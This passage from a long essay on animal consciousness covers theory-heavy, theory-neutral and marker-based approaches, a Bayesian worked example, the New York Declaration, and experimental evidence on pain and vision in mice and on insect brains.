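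Ginsburg and Jablonka think that most vertebrates, some arthropods and some molluscs, such as octopuses, can learn in this way. Bees seem to have most of the components, and fruit flies can connect an odour with a shock that comes seconds later. The proposal's weakness is that each feature on the list has its own critics. Rosenthal, or Carruthers in 1989, would say that the list leaves out the feature that matters most, and an animal's success at learning gives them no reason to change their minds.

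### Why no condition explains experience

Chalmers thinks that no such condition can explain experience. In his reply to Lloyd, he found it harder to believe that NETtalk is a *model* of experience than that it has some, because a model is supposed to explain what it models. He made the point more generally in "Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness". Biologists explained the gene by showing how DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on, because a gene is just whatever does that. But if neuroscientists showed exactly how the brain discriminates colours and broadcasts the result, it would still seem reasonable to ask why this comes with an experience of red. Chalmers raises a similar question about Baars's theory, asking why information should be felt because it is globally accessible.

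Chalmers objects that explaining how a brain discriminates information and acts on it doesn't explain why it has experience. Even if he is right, we can't use this objection to determine which systems have experience, because it applies to human brains as much as to fly brains. The missing explanation doesn't show that people lack experience, so it doesn't show that flies lack it either.

Chalmers suggests that we may have to accept the link between experience and global availability as a basic fact, much as physicists accept some laws without deriving them from anything deeper. But such a law is hard to extend to flies, because we learned it from people, who have a cortex, a workspace, beliefs, desires and unlimited associative learning all at once. A law that includes any one of these fits the human cases about as well as a law based only on availability, but the laws lead to different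 conclusions about whether a fly has experience.

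## How to weigh evidence from an animal that cannot report

Because people have all these features at once, researchers have to decide which ones to look for in animals and how much to assume beforehand. In *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, Birch (2020) distinguishes three approaches. A theory-heavy approach applies a theory of human experience to animals. A theory-neutral approach collects similarities in behaviour and anatomy and leaves theory for later. A theory-light approach, which Birch prefers, makes one modest assumption about what experience helps creatures do.

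### Starting from a theory

People can say what they see, so researchers can test a theory of human experience against what people report. A good theory would show which differences between people and flies matter for experience. Without one, it is hard to say why a fly's lack of a cortex should matter more than its lack of a backbone.

A theory can fit people perfectly and still leave open how much of the human arrangement experience requires. The human workspace broadcasts to systems for speech, planning, reasoning and working out what other people think. Someone who loses speech surely still has experiences, and so, probably, does someone who also loses track of what others think. But if we keep removing systems, we end up with something an engineer could build into a very simple robot. Birch points out that to know where to stop, we would already have to know which animals and which people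 with brain damage have experience, which is what we hoped to learn from the theory.

Other theories require less, but the evidence for them is weaker. Merker thinks that the midbrain can support experience without a cortex. He relies heavily on children with hydranencephaly, who are born with severe damage to the cortex. He interviewed carers and analysed thousands of their emails. The children turned towards things, and seemed to recognise their siblings and respond to them with emotion. But these children have varying amounts of cortex left, and they can't report what they experience. People with blindsight have an intact midbrain yet say they see nothing on the blind side. This also counts against Merker, unless Phillips is right that they see faintly.

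Birch describes a dilemma of demandingness. Evidence from people who can report supports only a demanding condition for experience, which no other animal fully meets. Many animals meet a less demanding condition, but the evidence for it has to come from people who can't report.

In *Can a marker approach exclude?*, Branding compares the theory-heavy approach to studying bottle openers by looking only at corkscrews. Someone who did this might conclude that opening a wine bottle requires a screw, although a device that pumps air under the cork also works. We can test a bottle opener by trying it, but we have no such test for experience in snails. A theory based on people could therefore give us reason to ascribe experience to animals that meet its conditions, but not to deny it to animals that don't.

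### Starting from behaviour

The theory-neutral approach is meant to avoid this problem. Branding notes that people could identify water long before they knew it was H2O, and perhaps we can identify experience before we have a theory of it. Tye's rule, that similar effects are evidence of similar causes unless something defeats the inference, is meant to work without such a theory.

Birch argues that the rule needs a theory after all. Rats' severed spinal cords can learn to avoid shocks, and a worm with 302 neurons can learn to avoid harmful things. If we don't want to infer that both feel pain, we have to say what defeats the inference. Tye denies that lacking a cortex defeats it, but his evidence is the same hydranencephaly cases that Merker uses. Anyone who doubts that those cases support Merker's theory will doubt them equally here. Insects make the problem worse, because their whole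 nervous system is organised differently from ours, and only a view about what experience depends on could show which of these differences don't defeat the inference.

This objection matters little for mice, because there are few possible defeaters in their case. But it makes Tye's rule least useful for flies and worms, where we most need it.

### Birch's facilitation hypothesis

Birch's theory-light approach rests on what he calls the facilitation hypothesis. On this hypothesis, a creature finds a cluster of mental tasks involving a thing easier when it perceives that thing consciously than when it perceives it unconsciously, other things being equal. Defenders of workspace, higher-order and midbrain theories can all accept this, though they will disagree about which tasks belong in the cluster. The hypothesis excludes the views that experience makes no difference to what a creature can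 do and that it helps only with verbal reports.

Birch suggests three abilities that may belong to the cluster:

- **Trace conditioning.** This is learning to connect two events with a gap between them, like the tone and the puff of air in Clark and Squire's experiment. Birch stresses that people also learned *when* to blink, so an animal that connects the events without learning the interval shows less.
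- **Rapid reversal learning.** Travers, Frith and Shea (2018) showed people arrowheads followed by a target on one side of a screen. People who saw the arrowheads learned which side they predicted, and adjusted within 100 trials when the experimenters reversed the rule. When a mask hid the arrowheads, people still responded faster on the side they pointed to, but didn't adjust to the reversal.
- **Cross-modal learning.** This is learning to connect, say, a smell with a sight. The evidence is mixed. One experiment suggested that people can connect a picture with a spoken name when they perceive both unconsciously, but some of them may have consciously heard a sound without recognising it as a name.

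Finding these abilities in an animal would not be enough, because a sceptic could say that the animal manages them without experience. Birch therefore proposes trying to make the animal perceive things unconsciously, for instance by masking them as experimenters do with people. If masking stopped all three kinds of learning but left simpler learning intact, the animal would show the same pattern as people do. The animal could not report whether the mask had worked, but Birch argues that this pattern would support both the conclusion that it had and the conclusion that the animal has experience. Otherwise, it would be a strange coincidence that one procedure disrupted just those abilities that depend on experience in people.

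In *How Should We Study Animal Consciousness Scientifically?* (Birch, Broom and colleagues, 2022), Andrew Crump suggests another way to check whether the mask works. An experimenter could train an animal to touch one part of a screen when it detects something and another part when it doesn't. If the animal reported that nothing was there but still responded to the stimulus better than chance in another task, the stimulus would be affecting it without its knowing. In the same collection, Victor Lamme notes that monkeys with damage to the primary visual cortex behave like this. Crump also suggests using visual illusions. In the Ponzo illusion, two equal lines look unequal because they lie between converging lines, and people experience it only when they consciously see the display. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, the circles around a central circle change how big it looks, even when people don't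 consciously see them. If masking abolished the first illusion but not the second in an animal, the animal would show the same specific pattern as people.

However, a mask might only weaken the signal. The animal would then fail difficult tasks before easy ones, whether or not it had any experience to lose. Results like those of Ben-Haim and colleagues are harder to explain this way, because their monkeys tended to make the *opposite* choice when the star was masked, rather than just doing worse. Two unconscious processes could still produce both patterns of choice.

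Marta Halina, David Harrison and Colin Klein raise a different worry in the same collection. Features that occur together may form a true cluster, with a common explanation, or a "clutter" that coincides by chance. They think researchers can't tell which without some account of the brain mechanisms involved. Birch could agree that such an account would help, but he doesn't want to choose one before the evidence is in. In 2020 he thought the evidence needed to settle the question for bees did not yet exist, partly because nobody had tested whether masking disrupts the relevant abilities in them.

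### The marker method

In their 2025 essay in *Science*, Andrews and colleagues defend a broader way of gathering evidence, the marker method. Sebo (2026), in *Everything and nothing is conscious*, describes its steps:

1. Researchers distinguish conscious from unconscious processing in people.
2. They identify features of behaviour or anatomy that reliably accompany conscious processing.
3. They look for those features in other animals, and raise their estimate of the probability of experience when they find them.

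In a passage that York University quotes, the essay argues that when experience best explains a behaviour in people, similar behaviour in an animal can be evidence that the animal has experience. The method therefore shares some of the problems of Tye's rule, but it treats each finding as a reason to adjust a probability, so the argument doesn't have to depend on a single marker.

The strength of a marker as evidence depends on how the animal produces it. Many researchers count motivational trade-offs as a marker of pain, such as when an animal puts up with something harmful to reach good food but not poor food. Nematode worms also make simple trade-offs, through a mechanism that may well be too simple for experience. Brown and Birch conclude in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of pain* that researchers should examine the kind of trade-off and its mechanism rather than abandon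 the marker. This is sensible, but researchers must still decide which mechanisms are too simple.

Sebo notes two possible biases. Researchers take their markers of experience from people, so they may overlook forms of experience unlike ours. They may also raise their estimates more when they find a marker than they lower them when they don't.

### Assuming that all animals have experience

Kristin Andrews draws a more radical conclusion from the worms in *New paper in Mind & Language*, which summarises her 2024 article "All animals are conscious". Researchers who find markers in a nematode can accept that the worm has experience, reject the markers it has, or stop using markers to decide which animals have experience. Andrews chooses the third option. She thinks that only a secure theory of consciousness could settle the matter, and that researchers will reach one sooner if they assume that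 all animals have experience and study *how* they experience things.

Her reasoning is partly about which animals scientists study. Closer to Truth's *Consciousness without complex brains* quotes her warning that those who look only at primates or mammals "may be overlooking the key piece to the consciousness puzzle". If consciousness depends on something that worms share with us, we will find it more easily in a worm, which has far fewer parts.

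The assumption has drawbacks. Sponges are animals but have no neurons, so it is unclear why the assumption should cover all animals rather than, say, only creatures with nervous systems. Sebo adds that an assumption can be useful for research without being probable, and that people who work with one for long may start to believe it. He reports that Mike Dacey would rather have no default assumption, and that Elliott Sober thinks we should avoid both wrongly ascribing experience and wrongly denying it.

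It is also unclear what could overturn the assumption. Andrews says in *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, a post on her website, that further study might show that some species lack experience. But Branding counts her among those who think a lack of markers is not evidence either way. If so, only the future theory could show that a worm has no experience. And if researchers build that theory by treating worms as cases of experience, it may fit worms because of that starting assumption.

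Andrews's proposal can still help researchers choose experiments. A researcher who supposes that flies have experience may compare how a fly behaves when it attends to something and when it doesn't, a comparison that someone who thinks flies have no experience might never make. The results will have to persuade people who don't share the assumption.

### A worked example

Invented numbers can illustrate what happens when markers accumulate. Suppose we give an animal a 0.2 probability of having experience before looking at any markers. We then find three markers, each three times as likely in an animal with experience as in one without.

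A probability of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4. Under Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, we multiply these odds by three for each independent marker. After three markers the odds are 27 to 4, a probability of about 0.87. But if all three markers reflect a single mechanism, so that an animal with one always has the others, the second and third add no evidence. We then multiply by three only once, which gives odds of 3 to 4, a probability of about 0.43. Whether the markers are independent therefore affects whether we conclude that the same animal probably has experience.

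The starting probability matters just as much:

| Starting probability (illustrative) | Three independent markers | Three markers that count as one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.75 |

A sceptic who starts with a 0.02 probability that the animal has experience will still doubt it after three independent markers, while someone who starts at 0.5 will be fairly confident after one, and both will have done the arithmetic correctly. For creatures that resemble clear cases of experience, Sebo recommends starting somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75, or with a range such as 0.1 to 0.9. If we start with that last range, three markers that aren't independent and count as only one piece of evidence still leave the probability anywhere between 0.25 and 0.96.

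Pieces of evidence are "independent" here if nothing but experience links them. Birch wants the abilities he looks for to occur together, and each still counts in full if they do so only because experience makes all of them possible. They count for less if something else links them, such as a learning circuit that could work with or without experience. Limping, licking a wound and guarding it might likewise all depend on one circuit that responds to injury. Halina, Harrison and Klein are right that telling these possibilities apart takes some knowledge of mechanisms.

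If finding a marker makes experience more probable, failing to find it must make experience less probable, but the change can be tiny. For example, if 90 per cent of animals with experience have a marker and 30 per cent of those without experience do, then not finding it in an animal lowers the probability that the animal has experience from 0.2 to about 0.03. If the figures are 3 per cent and 1 per cent, the probability stays at almost exactly 0.2. Speech is like the second marker because hardly any animals have it, so a mouse's lack of speech is very weak evidence that it feels nothing.

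The least certain number in the example is the factor of three. We can compare what people do with things they consciously see and things they don't, but this doesn't show how often creatures without experience evolve the same abilities. To measure that, we would need animals that we already knew lacked experience. So 0.87 and any similar figures are estimates, not measurements. Using the numbers is still helpful because it requires people who disagree about flies to say whether they disagree about the starting point, the strength of the markers or how many separate markers there are.

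### The New York Declaration

On 19 April 2024, at a conference at New York University, Andrews, Birch and Sebo launched *The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (2024). It makes three claims:

1. There is "strong scientific support" for ascribing conscious experience to other mammals and to birds.
2. There is "at least a realistic possibility" of conscious experience in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including at minimum insects, octopuses and their relatives, and crustaceans such as crabs.
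3. When there is a realistic possibility that an animal has conscious experience, it is irresponsible to ignore this in decisions that affect the animal.

The declaration groups mice with dogs and flies with fish. Signing it doesn't commit anyone to the view that flies have experience, and Andrews writes that the organisers did not conclude that insects "obviously are conscious". Quanta Magazine's *Insects and Other Animals Have Consciousness, Experts Declare* reports that 39 researchers had signed by launch day, including Chalmers, Chittka, the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Christof Koch, and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Seth said it was more carefully worded than its predecessor, the 2012 Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness. Birch counted 536 signatories by January 2025.

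Andrews says the organisers chose a declaration over a review article because a review reflects only its authors' views, whereas a declaration could show broad agreement. The organisers invited people who already agreed, and *Announcing The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* asked that signatories have relevant expertise, such as graduate education in science, philosophy or policy. The list of signatories therefore shows that many qualified people accept the three claims, but not what proportion of researchers do.

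Hakwan Lau, the neuroscientist behind perceptual reality monitoring, criticised the declaration in *Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress* (The Transmitter, November 2024). He would like to believe that mammals and birds probably have experience, but considers the findings far from definitive. He objects that the declaration's supporters rely on learning, memory, problem-solving and other flexible behaviour, which can occur without experience. He cites blindsight, and adds that headless insects and even plants show some signs of learning. Lau concludes that none of the evidence points unequivocally to experience, and that claims of strong support wrongly suggest that scientists can already measure it reliably. He also doubts that there is "wide agreement", given sceptics such as LeDoux, and finds the case for birds especially unclear.

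Birch replied to Lau that experience and the capacities behind flexible behaviour are different concepts but may in fact be the same thing, or at least closely related. In his dialogue, the moderate character adds that blindsight is a rare abnormality, and that we have no reason to think unfelt emotions and moods generally drive what people do. Blindsight shows that some visually guided behaviour can occur without experience, but we would need much more evidence to show that an animal could eat, explore, learn and nurse its injuries for a lifetime without any.

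Lau's demand for unequivocal evidence is also too strict. A marker that is three times as likely with experience as without it is evidence of experience, even if it turns up in many creatures that feel nothing. But he is right that a long list of flexible behaviours may contain less independent evidence than it seems to, because many of them could depend on the same general ability to learn. This matters more for flies than for mice, since the case for mice also rests on ancestry and brain structure. The declaration's second claim is easier to defend than its first, because someone who puts the probability of experience at only 0.43, as in the example, can still call it a realistic possibility.

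Lau also fears that the declaration will lead the public to hear that experts have declared insects conscious, and Quanta Magazine came close to saying so in its headline. He reports that statements about fish sentience have made it harder to fund some research, and he thinks serious scientists may stop respecting the field if its members announce conclusions through the media before they have enough evidence. These are reasons to be careful about publicity, but they aren't evidence about whether a fish or a fly feels anything.

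### Caution without an answer

The declaration's third claim, unlike the other two, is about ethics. Someone can accept it and still think that insects probably have no experience. A parent may lock away an unlabelled bottle in case it contains poison, but doing so isn't evidence that it does. Similarly, a law that protects crabs is not evidence that crabs feel pain. Even the sceptic in Birch's dialogue, who doesn't think science can show that animals have experience, says that this doubt doesn't justify mistreating them and that welfare policy may err on the side of caution.

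Birch's moderate character goes further and argues that ethics should affect what scientists are willing to accept. He borrows William James's idea that we risk two mistakes, believing something false and failing to believe something true. Scientists traditionally try harder to avoid the first, and the moderate thinks this is the wrong balance when animals may suffer because of what scientists decline to say. But we can give weight to that suffering without lowering the standard of evidence if we report a probability as honestly as possible and then ask what to do about it.

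Even if everyone agrees on the probability that an animal has experiences, what to do is far from obvious. The declaration doesn't say how probable a "realistic possibility" has to be. Birch wrote in 2020 that there is a case for precautions towards bees and other insects, but that we have "no real grip" on what would count as proportionate. Godfrey-Smith told Quanta Magazine that our relationship with insects may always be somewhat antagonistic, because some eat our crops and mosquitoes carry diseases.

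Sebo describes two ways to act under this uncertainty. On a precautionary view, we compare how bad each mistake would be and avoid the worse one. If it is a realistic possibility that the animal has experience, it may then matter little whether the probability is 0.43 or 0.87. On the other view, we multiply the probability that an animal has experience by how much it could suffer if it does. If an ant had a 10 per cent chance of having experience and could suffer a tenth as much as a person, its worst pain would count for about 1 per cent as much as a person's. On this view, counting three markers as independent when they are really one would roughly double the weight we give to an animal's pain.

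## Mice

Dogs and mice have so much in common that one can examine each main difference between them and ask whether it could determine if a mouse feels anything.

### What a dog has that a mouse lacks

The most obvious difference between a mouse's brain and a cat's or dog's is size. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues, who count cell nuclei in samples of brain tissue turned into a uniform liquid, estimate that the cortex contains about 14 million neurons in a mouse, 250 million in a cat, 530 million in a dog and 16 billion in a person. A dog has almost 40 times as many as a mouse, and a person has about 30 times as many as a dog. Someone who thinks the first gap matters for experience and the second doesn't has to explain why experience should begin somewhere between 14 million and 250 million cortical neurons.

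Human cases suggest that the number of neurons in itself matters little for experience. About four fifths of a person's neurons are in the cerebellum, and a few people are born without one. They may walk unsteadily and slur their words, but they can describe what they see and feel. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's cortex to stop severe epilepsy, and the child still has experiences. All these people have far more neurons left than a mouse, so mice could still fall below some minimum, but these cases give no evidence that there is one. A small cortex is more likely to limit the detail of an animal's experience than to prevent experience altogether. A mouse sees less sharply than a cat, but a short-sighted person without glasses can still see.

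A dog's cortex is also folded, while a mouse's is smooth. Folding seems to depend mostly on size. The capybara, a very large rodent, has a folded cortex, and the marmoset, a small monkey, has an almost smooth one.

Dogs appear to show feelings much more clearly than mice do. In 2019 Juliane Kaminski and colleagues reported that dogs have a well-developed muscle for raising the inner eyebrow, which makes their eyes look larger and sadder. In wolves the muscle is small or missing. An earlier study found that shelter dogs that raised their eyebrows more often found new homes sooner. The difference in this muscle isn't good evidence that wolves feel less than dogs. Mice and rats also express themselves in ways that people miss. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp found that rats chirp when tickled, at about 50 kilohertz, more than twice as high as people can hear.

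Rodents can do more than people often suppose, though dogs may be cleverer than mice in some ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence Concerning Animal Consciousness*, recordings from rats' brains show the hippocampus "replaying" routes through a maze, including routes the rat has never taken. This may be how a rat considers where to go. Even if rats couldn't do this, it would be little evidence that they can't feel a burn.

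### The same brain plan and the same anaesthetics

Signals from a mouse's eyes, ears and skin reach its cortex through the thalamus, as they do in dogs and people, and the cortex sends signals back. Mice also have an anterior cingulate cortex and a prelimbic cortex, areas that many researchers think are important for human feelings. These similarities help explain why researchers widely agree that all healthy adult mammals have experience, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not call this a consensus. Panksepp argued that mammals share seven basic emotional systems, including fear, rage and play, with circuits in the midbrain, and that these systems produce felt emotions without help from any higher process. The argument from shared anatomy does not depend on this claim, because mice also have much of the relevant cortex.

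Anaesthetics affect mice much as they affect dogs and people. Vets and doctors measure the strength of an anaesthetic gas by the concentration that stops half of patients moving in response to a surgical cut or a similar stimulus. For isoflurane, this is about 1.1 to 1.4 per cent in all three species. This similarity is only limited evidence about experience, because the gas stops these movements mainly by acting on the spinal cord. In 1993 Ira Rampil and colleagues found that rats needed about the same concentration after their forebrains were removed.

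In 2020 Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum studied how anaesthetics affect large neurons deep in the mouse cortex. The longest branches of these neurons, the apical dendrites, reach up to the surface of the cortex. In awake mice, stimulating these dendrites made the cell body fire strongly. Each of three anaesthetics blocked this effect.

In *Continuous flash suppression responses in mouse visual cortex*, Bassler, Emming and colleagues (2026) showed awake and anaesthetised mice a striped pattern in one eye and a flashing patchwork in the other. In people, the patchwork can keep the pattern out of awareness for some time. In awake mice, it weakened the response of 30 per cent of the neurons that preferred the stripes. It also weakened responses under anaesthesia, so this effect doesn't require the mouse to be conscious. But when the patchwork disappeared and the stripes remained, the response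 recovered only in awake mice. The mice were not reporting anything, and nobody knows whether rodents experience the switching between two images that people do, so the results show only that part of the response depends on being awake.

### Feeling a whisker move

Researchers can also train a mouse to respond when it detects something, and then change what happens in its cortex. Naoya Takahashi and colleagues did this in *Active cortical dendrites modulate perception* (2016), with mice that learned to lick when a device moved one of their whiskers. The mice noticed the slightest movements only some of the time. The researchers recorded calcium signals in the apical dendrites of the same type of deep neuron, in the part of the cortex that deals with touch. According to *Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness*, these signals predicted whether a mouse would respond to a barely detectable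 movement.

Takahashi and colleagues then inhibited the dendrites with drugs. This raised the threshold, so a whisker had to move further before the mice responded. Exciting the dendrites with light lowered the threshold, and the mice also licked more often when no whisker had moved. In later experiments, inhibiting a part of the thalamus that exchanges signals with this area also raised the threshold.

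The light may have made the mice feel a touch that wasn't there. *Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness* describes this interpretation as bold but highly plausible, since stimulating the human brain can produce illusory sensations. However, signal detection theory also predicts more correct responses together with more false alarms when an animal lowers its criterion for responding. The light may have made the mice readier to lick on weak evidence, or it may have strengthened a signal that guides licking without being felt, and mice, unlike people, can't tell us which happened.

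Whyte, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *A burst-dependent thalamocortical substrate for perceptual awareness*, built a computer simulation of this circuit that reproduced the mice's results. They counted the simulation as detecting a touch whenever its neurons fired more than a set number of times. This is a reasonable way to model detection, but it can't show whether a mouse that detects a touch also experiences it. They also warn that the mechanism may not generalise from this simple task to the more complex ones researchers use with people.

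The whisker experiments show that a mouse's responses to touch depend on a cortical circuit that people also have. This supports the view that mice have experiences if that circuit produces experience in people. But *Apical amplification*, a 2021 article that defends a role for the circuit's apical dendrites in consciousness, concedes that direct evidence for such a role is extremely hard to obtain.

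### Blindsight in mice

Rodents that lose their visual cortex can still detect simple things by sight but become much worse at telling things apart. *Mouse visual cortex areas represent perceptual and semantic features* reports that after researchers silenced the visual areas on one side of the brain, mice could no longer sort patterns into categories they had learned. But three of the five mice kept working through many trials. Nobody knew whether such animals still had visual experiences or something like blindsight.

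Bhatla, Cheong and colleagues (2026), in *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision*, designed a test to find out:

1. A mouse ran on a floating ball, which moved it through a virtual world on screens. When a target appeared in the centre and another to one side, only the side target earned a reward. When the central target appeared alone, the mouse had to run to that one. The mice chose correctly more than 95 per cent of the time.
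2. The researchers removed the primary visual cortex on the left, which deals with what is on the right. When targets then appeared in the centre and on the right, the mice mostly ran to the centre, as if the right one weren't there.
3. The researchers also showed the right target on its own. The mice now ran to the right more often than when the central target was present, and more often than when the screens were blank.

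Of 16 mice, 14 acted blind on the right, and eight of these 14 (57 per cent) showed the pattern that resembles blindsight. Similarly, about 60 per cent of people who lose conscious vision after such damage have blindsight.

Bhatla and colleagues tested whether the operation merely made things on the right less noticeable, so that mice ran to the central target whenever both were present. They dimmed the right target for mice with intact brains until the mice ran to the centre instead. These mice could not tell a dim target on its own from a blank screen, but after the operation the same mice could tell a bright one from a blank screen. The explanation therefore fails in the conditions tested. The researchers accept, however, that some other way of making the target less noticeable might reproduce the pattern, and that a better test would use the same display to measure both kinds of vision.

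More surprisingly, mice again behaved as if they had blindsight when a drug silenced the hippocampus on one side for a few hours. Destroying it had no such effect, and people with damage to the hippocampus don't report losing their sight. Bhatla and colleagues suggest that the brain comes to use another pathway after permanent damage. This would have to happen quickly, because mice tested after a one-day break did as well as those tested after ten days. People with transient global amnesia, in whom the hippocampus seems to work badly for several hours, can't form new memories but generally still see normally. So the test may measure something other than experience, such as the ability to keep a target in mind long enough to apply a rule to it.

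Even if the test works as intended, a sceptic can object, as with the rhesus monkeys and the masked stars, that unconscious processes could produce both kinds of response. Andrew Crump and Birch (2022), in *Animal Consciousness: The Interplay of Neural and Behavioural Evidence*, think that similar experiments on monkeys with brain damage bear more directly on whether conscious vision in monkeys, if they have it, depends on the same brain areas as in people. The same applies to mice.

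The resemblance to people with blindsight is still some evidence that mice normally have conscious vision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement states that researchers had never successfully applied such methods to rodents, so Bhatla and colleagues' results fill a gap in the evidence if others can repeat them.

Masking may also help to fill it. The Allen Institute's *Delving into the science of a mystifying optical illusion* describes experiments in which a second image hid an earlier one from mice. The researchers report on Tiny Blue Dot's project page, *The Necessity of Visual Cortex for Backward Masking in Mice*, that the mask worked when it followed the first image by 17 milliseconds, but that mice could detect the first image when the gap was longer than 50 milliseconds. Researchers could therefore try Birch's masking test on mice. This may not be easy in every rodent,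 since an earlier study was titled *Human-like perceptual masking is difficult to observe in rats*.

### Pained faces and painkillers

In 2010 Dale Langford and colleagues studied whether mice show pain in their faces. They filmed mice before and after injecting dilute acetic acid into the belly, which makes mice writhe. Observers who didn't know which condition each picture came from scored five features from 0 to 2, including how tightly the eyes were closed and how the ears and whiskers were positioned. Doctors assess pain in newborn babies in much the same way. The mice's scores rose after the injection, and morphine reduced them.

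The researchers also damaged the insula in some of the mice. In people, this area of cortex is linked to the unpleasantness of pain. The mice with this damage grimaced less but writhed as much as before, so the grimace is not just part of the writhing reflex. It could still be an unconscious signal to other mice, but then its dependence on the insula would be a coincidence.

Rodents also treat their own injuries, in a sense. In 2001 Francis Colpaert and colleagues let rats drink a solution of the opioid fentanyl. Rats with arthritis drank more of it than healthy rats, and they drank less when they were also given a drug that reduced the inflammation. Because opioids can be pleasant even for animals that aren't in pain, Tamara King and colleagues used a different kind of drug in 2009, giving it to rats in one of two chambers. Rats with an injured nerve later preferred that chamber, but uninjured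 rats did not, so the drug seems to have been rewarding only because it relieved something. Seeking out a place where a leg stopped hurting takes more than the spinal cord, which can learn to hold up a leg even when it is cut off from the brain.

In 2011 Chaoling Qu and colleagues found that destroying part of the anterior cingulate cortex removed this preference, although the rats still pulled away from a light touch on the injured side. People who have had surgery on the cingulate for severe pain sometimes say that they still feel the pain but mind it less. The rats behaved as we would expect if they, too, still felt the pain but minded it less.

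### Why drugs that work in mice often fail in people

Sceptics can point out that treatments based on studies of fear and pain in rodents have often disappointed in people. Drugs that block the receptor for substance P, a chemical involved in signalling injury, reduced signs of pain in rodents but failed as painkillers in people. Drugs that block a receptor for a stress hormone made rodents behave less anxiously but did little for anxious or depressed patients. If LeDoux is right that defensive behaviour and the feeling of fear come from separate circuits, a drug could reduce defensive behaviour in mice without relieving anxiety in people.

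The explanation is plausible for some of these failures, because many tests measured only how quickly an animal pulled its paw away or how long it froze. But the mouse may still have had feelings. The drug may have affected its behaviour and left those feelings unchanged, as it did in the patients. Many drugs that protected rodents' brains after a stroke have also failed in people, even though both rodents and people have strokes. Species differ in their receptors and in how they break down drugs, although morphine and local anaesthetics work in both mice and people. A disease that researchers produce in a young mouse in a week may also differ from one that develops in a person over years.

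Using mice to study feelings is also in tension with doubting that they have any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when researchers use an animal as a model of pain, fear or depression, the model's value seems to depend on the animal having a version of that state. A sceptic can reply that researchers need only the mechanism that detects injury, which works the same way whether or not the mouse feels anything. Studying that mechanism may be enough to develop a drug that numbs a nerve, but it is much less clear that it is enough to develop one that makes people less miserable.

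### Could dogs have experience and mice not?

If dogs have experience but mice don't, dogs must have something that experience requires and mice lack. It would also mean that the mouse's grimaces, its use of painkillers and its apparent blindsight all come from processes without experience, while similar behaviour in dogs comes from processes with it.

The main sceptics don't defend the view that dogs have experience but mice don't. Edmund Rolls belongs to a small minority who think experience requires parts of the prefrontal cortex that are especially enlarged in primates, which would exclude both dogs and mice. LeDoux reserves the most advanced form of consciousness for humans but thinks other mammals plausibly have the simplest form. Humphrey has speculated that experience came with warm blood, and so belongs to mammals and birds. Dehaene wrote in 2014 that he wouldn't be surprised if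 all mammals turned out to have a conscious workspace. Cecilia Heyes, who criticises much of the evidence, assumes on what she calls non-scientific grounds that many animals have conscious states.

Evolution makes it even harder to believe that people and dogs have experience but mice don't. Mice are slightly more closely related to people than dogs are, so experience would have had to evolve separately in the ancestors of people and of dogs, or the ancestors of mice would have had to lose it. Animals do lose abilities they no longer use, as cave fish have lost their sight. But mice still have to find food, avoid owls and rest an injured leg, and if experience helps dogs do such things, it is hard to see why mice would have stopped needing it.

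## Flies and bees

Mice share a basic brain plan with humans, which supports the case that they have experiences. Insects lack that plan, so to argue that flies have experiences, one has to show either that their brains perform similar functions in a different way or that experience best explains some of their behavior.

Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, mapped the brain of one adult female fruit fly and found 139,255 neurons, with 54.5 million connections (synapses) between them. Birch puts the number of neurons in a bee at about a million, while a mouse has about 14 million in its cortex alone. But insect brains are densely connected. The fly's has about 7.4 synapses per cubic micrometre, compared with fewer than one in the cortex of a mammal.

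A fly has far fewer neurons than a mouse, but these numbers don't establish how many neurons experience requires. Even people born without a cerebellum have billions of neurons, so their cases are of little help in judging a brain with 140,000. The wiring diagram is more useful than the neuron counts because researchers can check it for the circuit that a particular theory requires, though they can't use it to choose the theory.

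### The midbrain and the central complex

Merker's midbrain theory suits insects better than most theories do because it doesn't require a cortex. According to *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, Merker starts from the fact that an animal has to settle what to aim at, what to do, and which of its needs comes first. Each answer affects the others. A thirsty deer that smells a wolf near the stream has to weigh its thirst against the danger before deciding which way to walk. Merker thinks the upper brainstem combines this information and that experience depends on this. He gives an important role to the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that helps turn the eyes and head towards things.

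In 2016 the neuroscientist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein extended the theory to insects. In outline, they argued:

1. In vertebrates, the midbrain structures that model the moving animal in its surroundings are enough for experience.
2. Insects have structures that do the same job, above all the central complex, a group of connected regions in the middle of the brain.
3. So insects have experience.

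The second premise has fairly good support. When an insect turns, its central complex uses an efference copy to cancel the effect of the turn on what it sees. The central complex can also keep track of the insect's heading for a while after a landmark disappears. *Phenomenal interface theory* (Klein and Barron, 2025) describes how the central complex works with the mushroom bodies, which store what the insect has learned about the things around it. The insect's needs also affect how it responds. For example, smells associated with food attract a fly only when it is hungry.

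Klein and Barron now put less weight on the comparison with the midbrain and more on the problem that both structures solve. A foraging bee has to choose between nectar and pollen, save energy, avoid predators and decide when to go home. She can't give each option a single score by a fixed formula, because the value of nectar depends on her own hunger and on what the colony needs. Her brain therefore has to estimate several values for each possible action. To do this, it must first convert sights, smells, memories and hunger into a common form. Klein and Barron call whatever does the conversion a "phenomenal interface". They think it gives the bee a simple first-person perspective, because it represents things as near to or far from *here*, and as good or bad for *her*.

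Klein and Barron acknowledge that they assume, rather than prove, that activity in structures of this kind is enough for experience. This is a large assumption, because a phone can show its owner a map centred on where she is standing and rank nearby restaurants by distance and price, but few people think it has a point of view. They reply that a system must solve the problem the way brains do, which they think room-cleaning robots don't. But they also say that nobody yet knows exactly what brains compute when they solve it. Until we know, we can't check whether a bee and a person compute the same thing.

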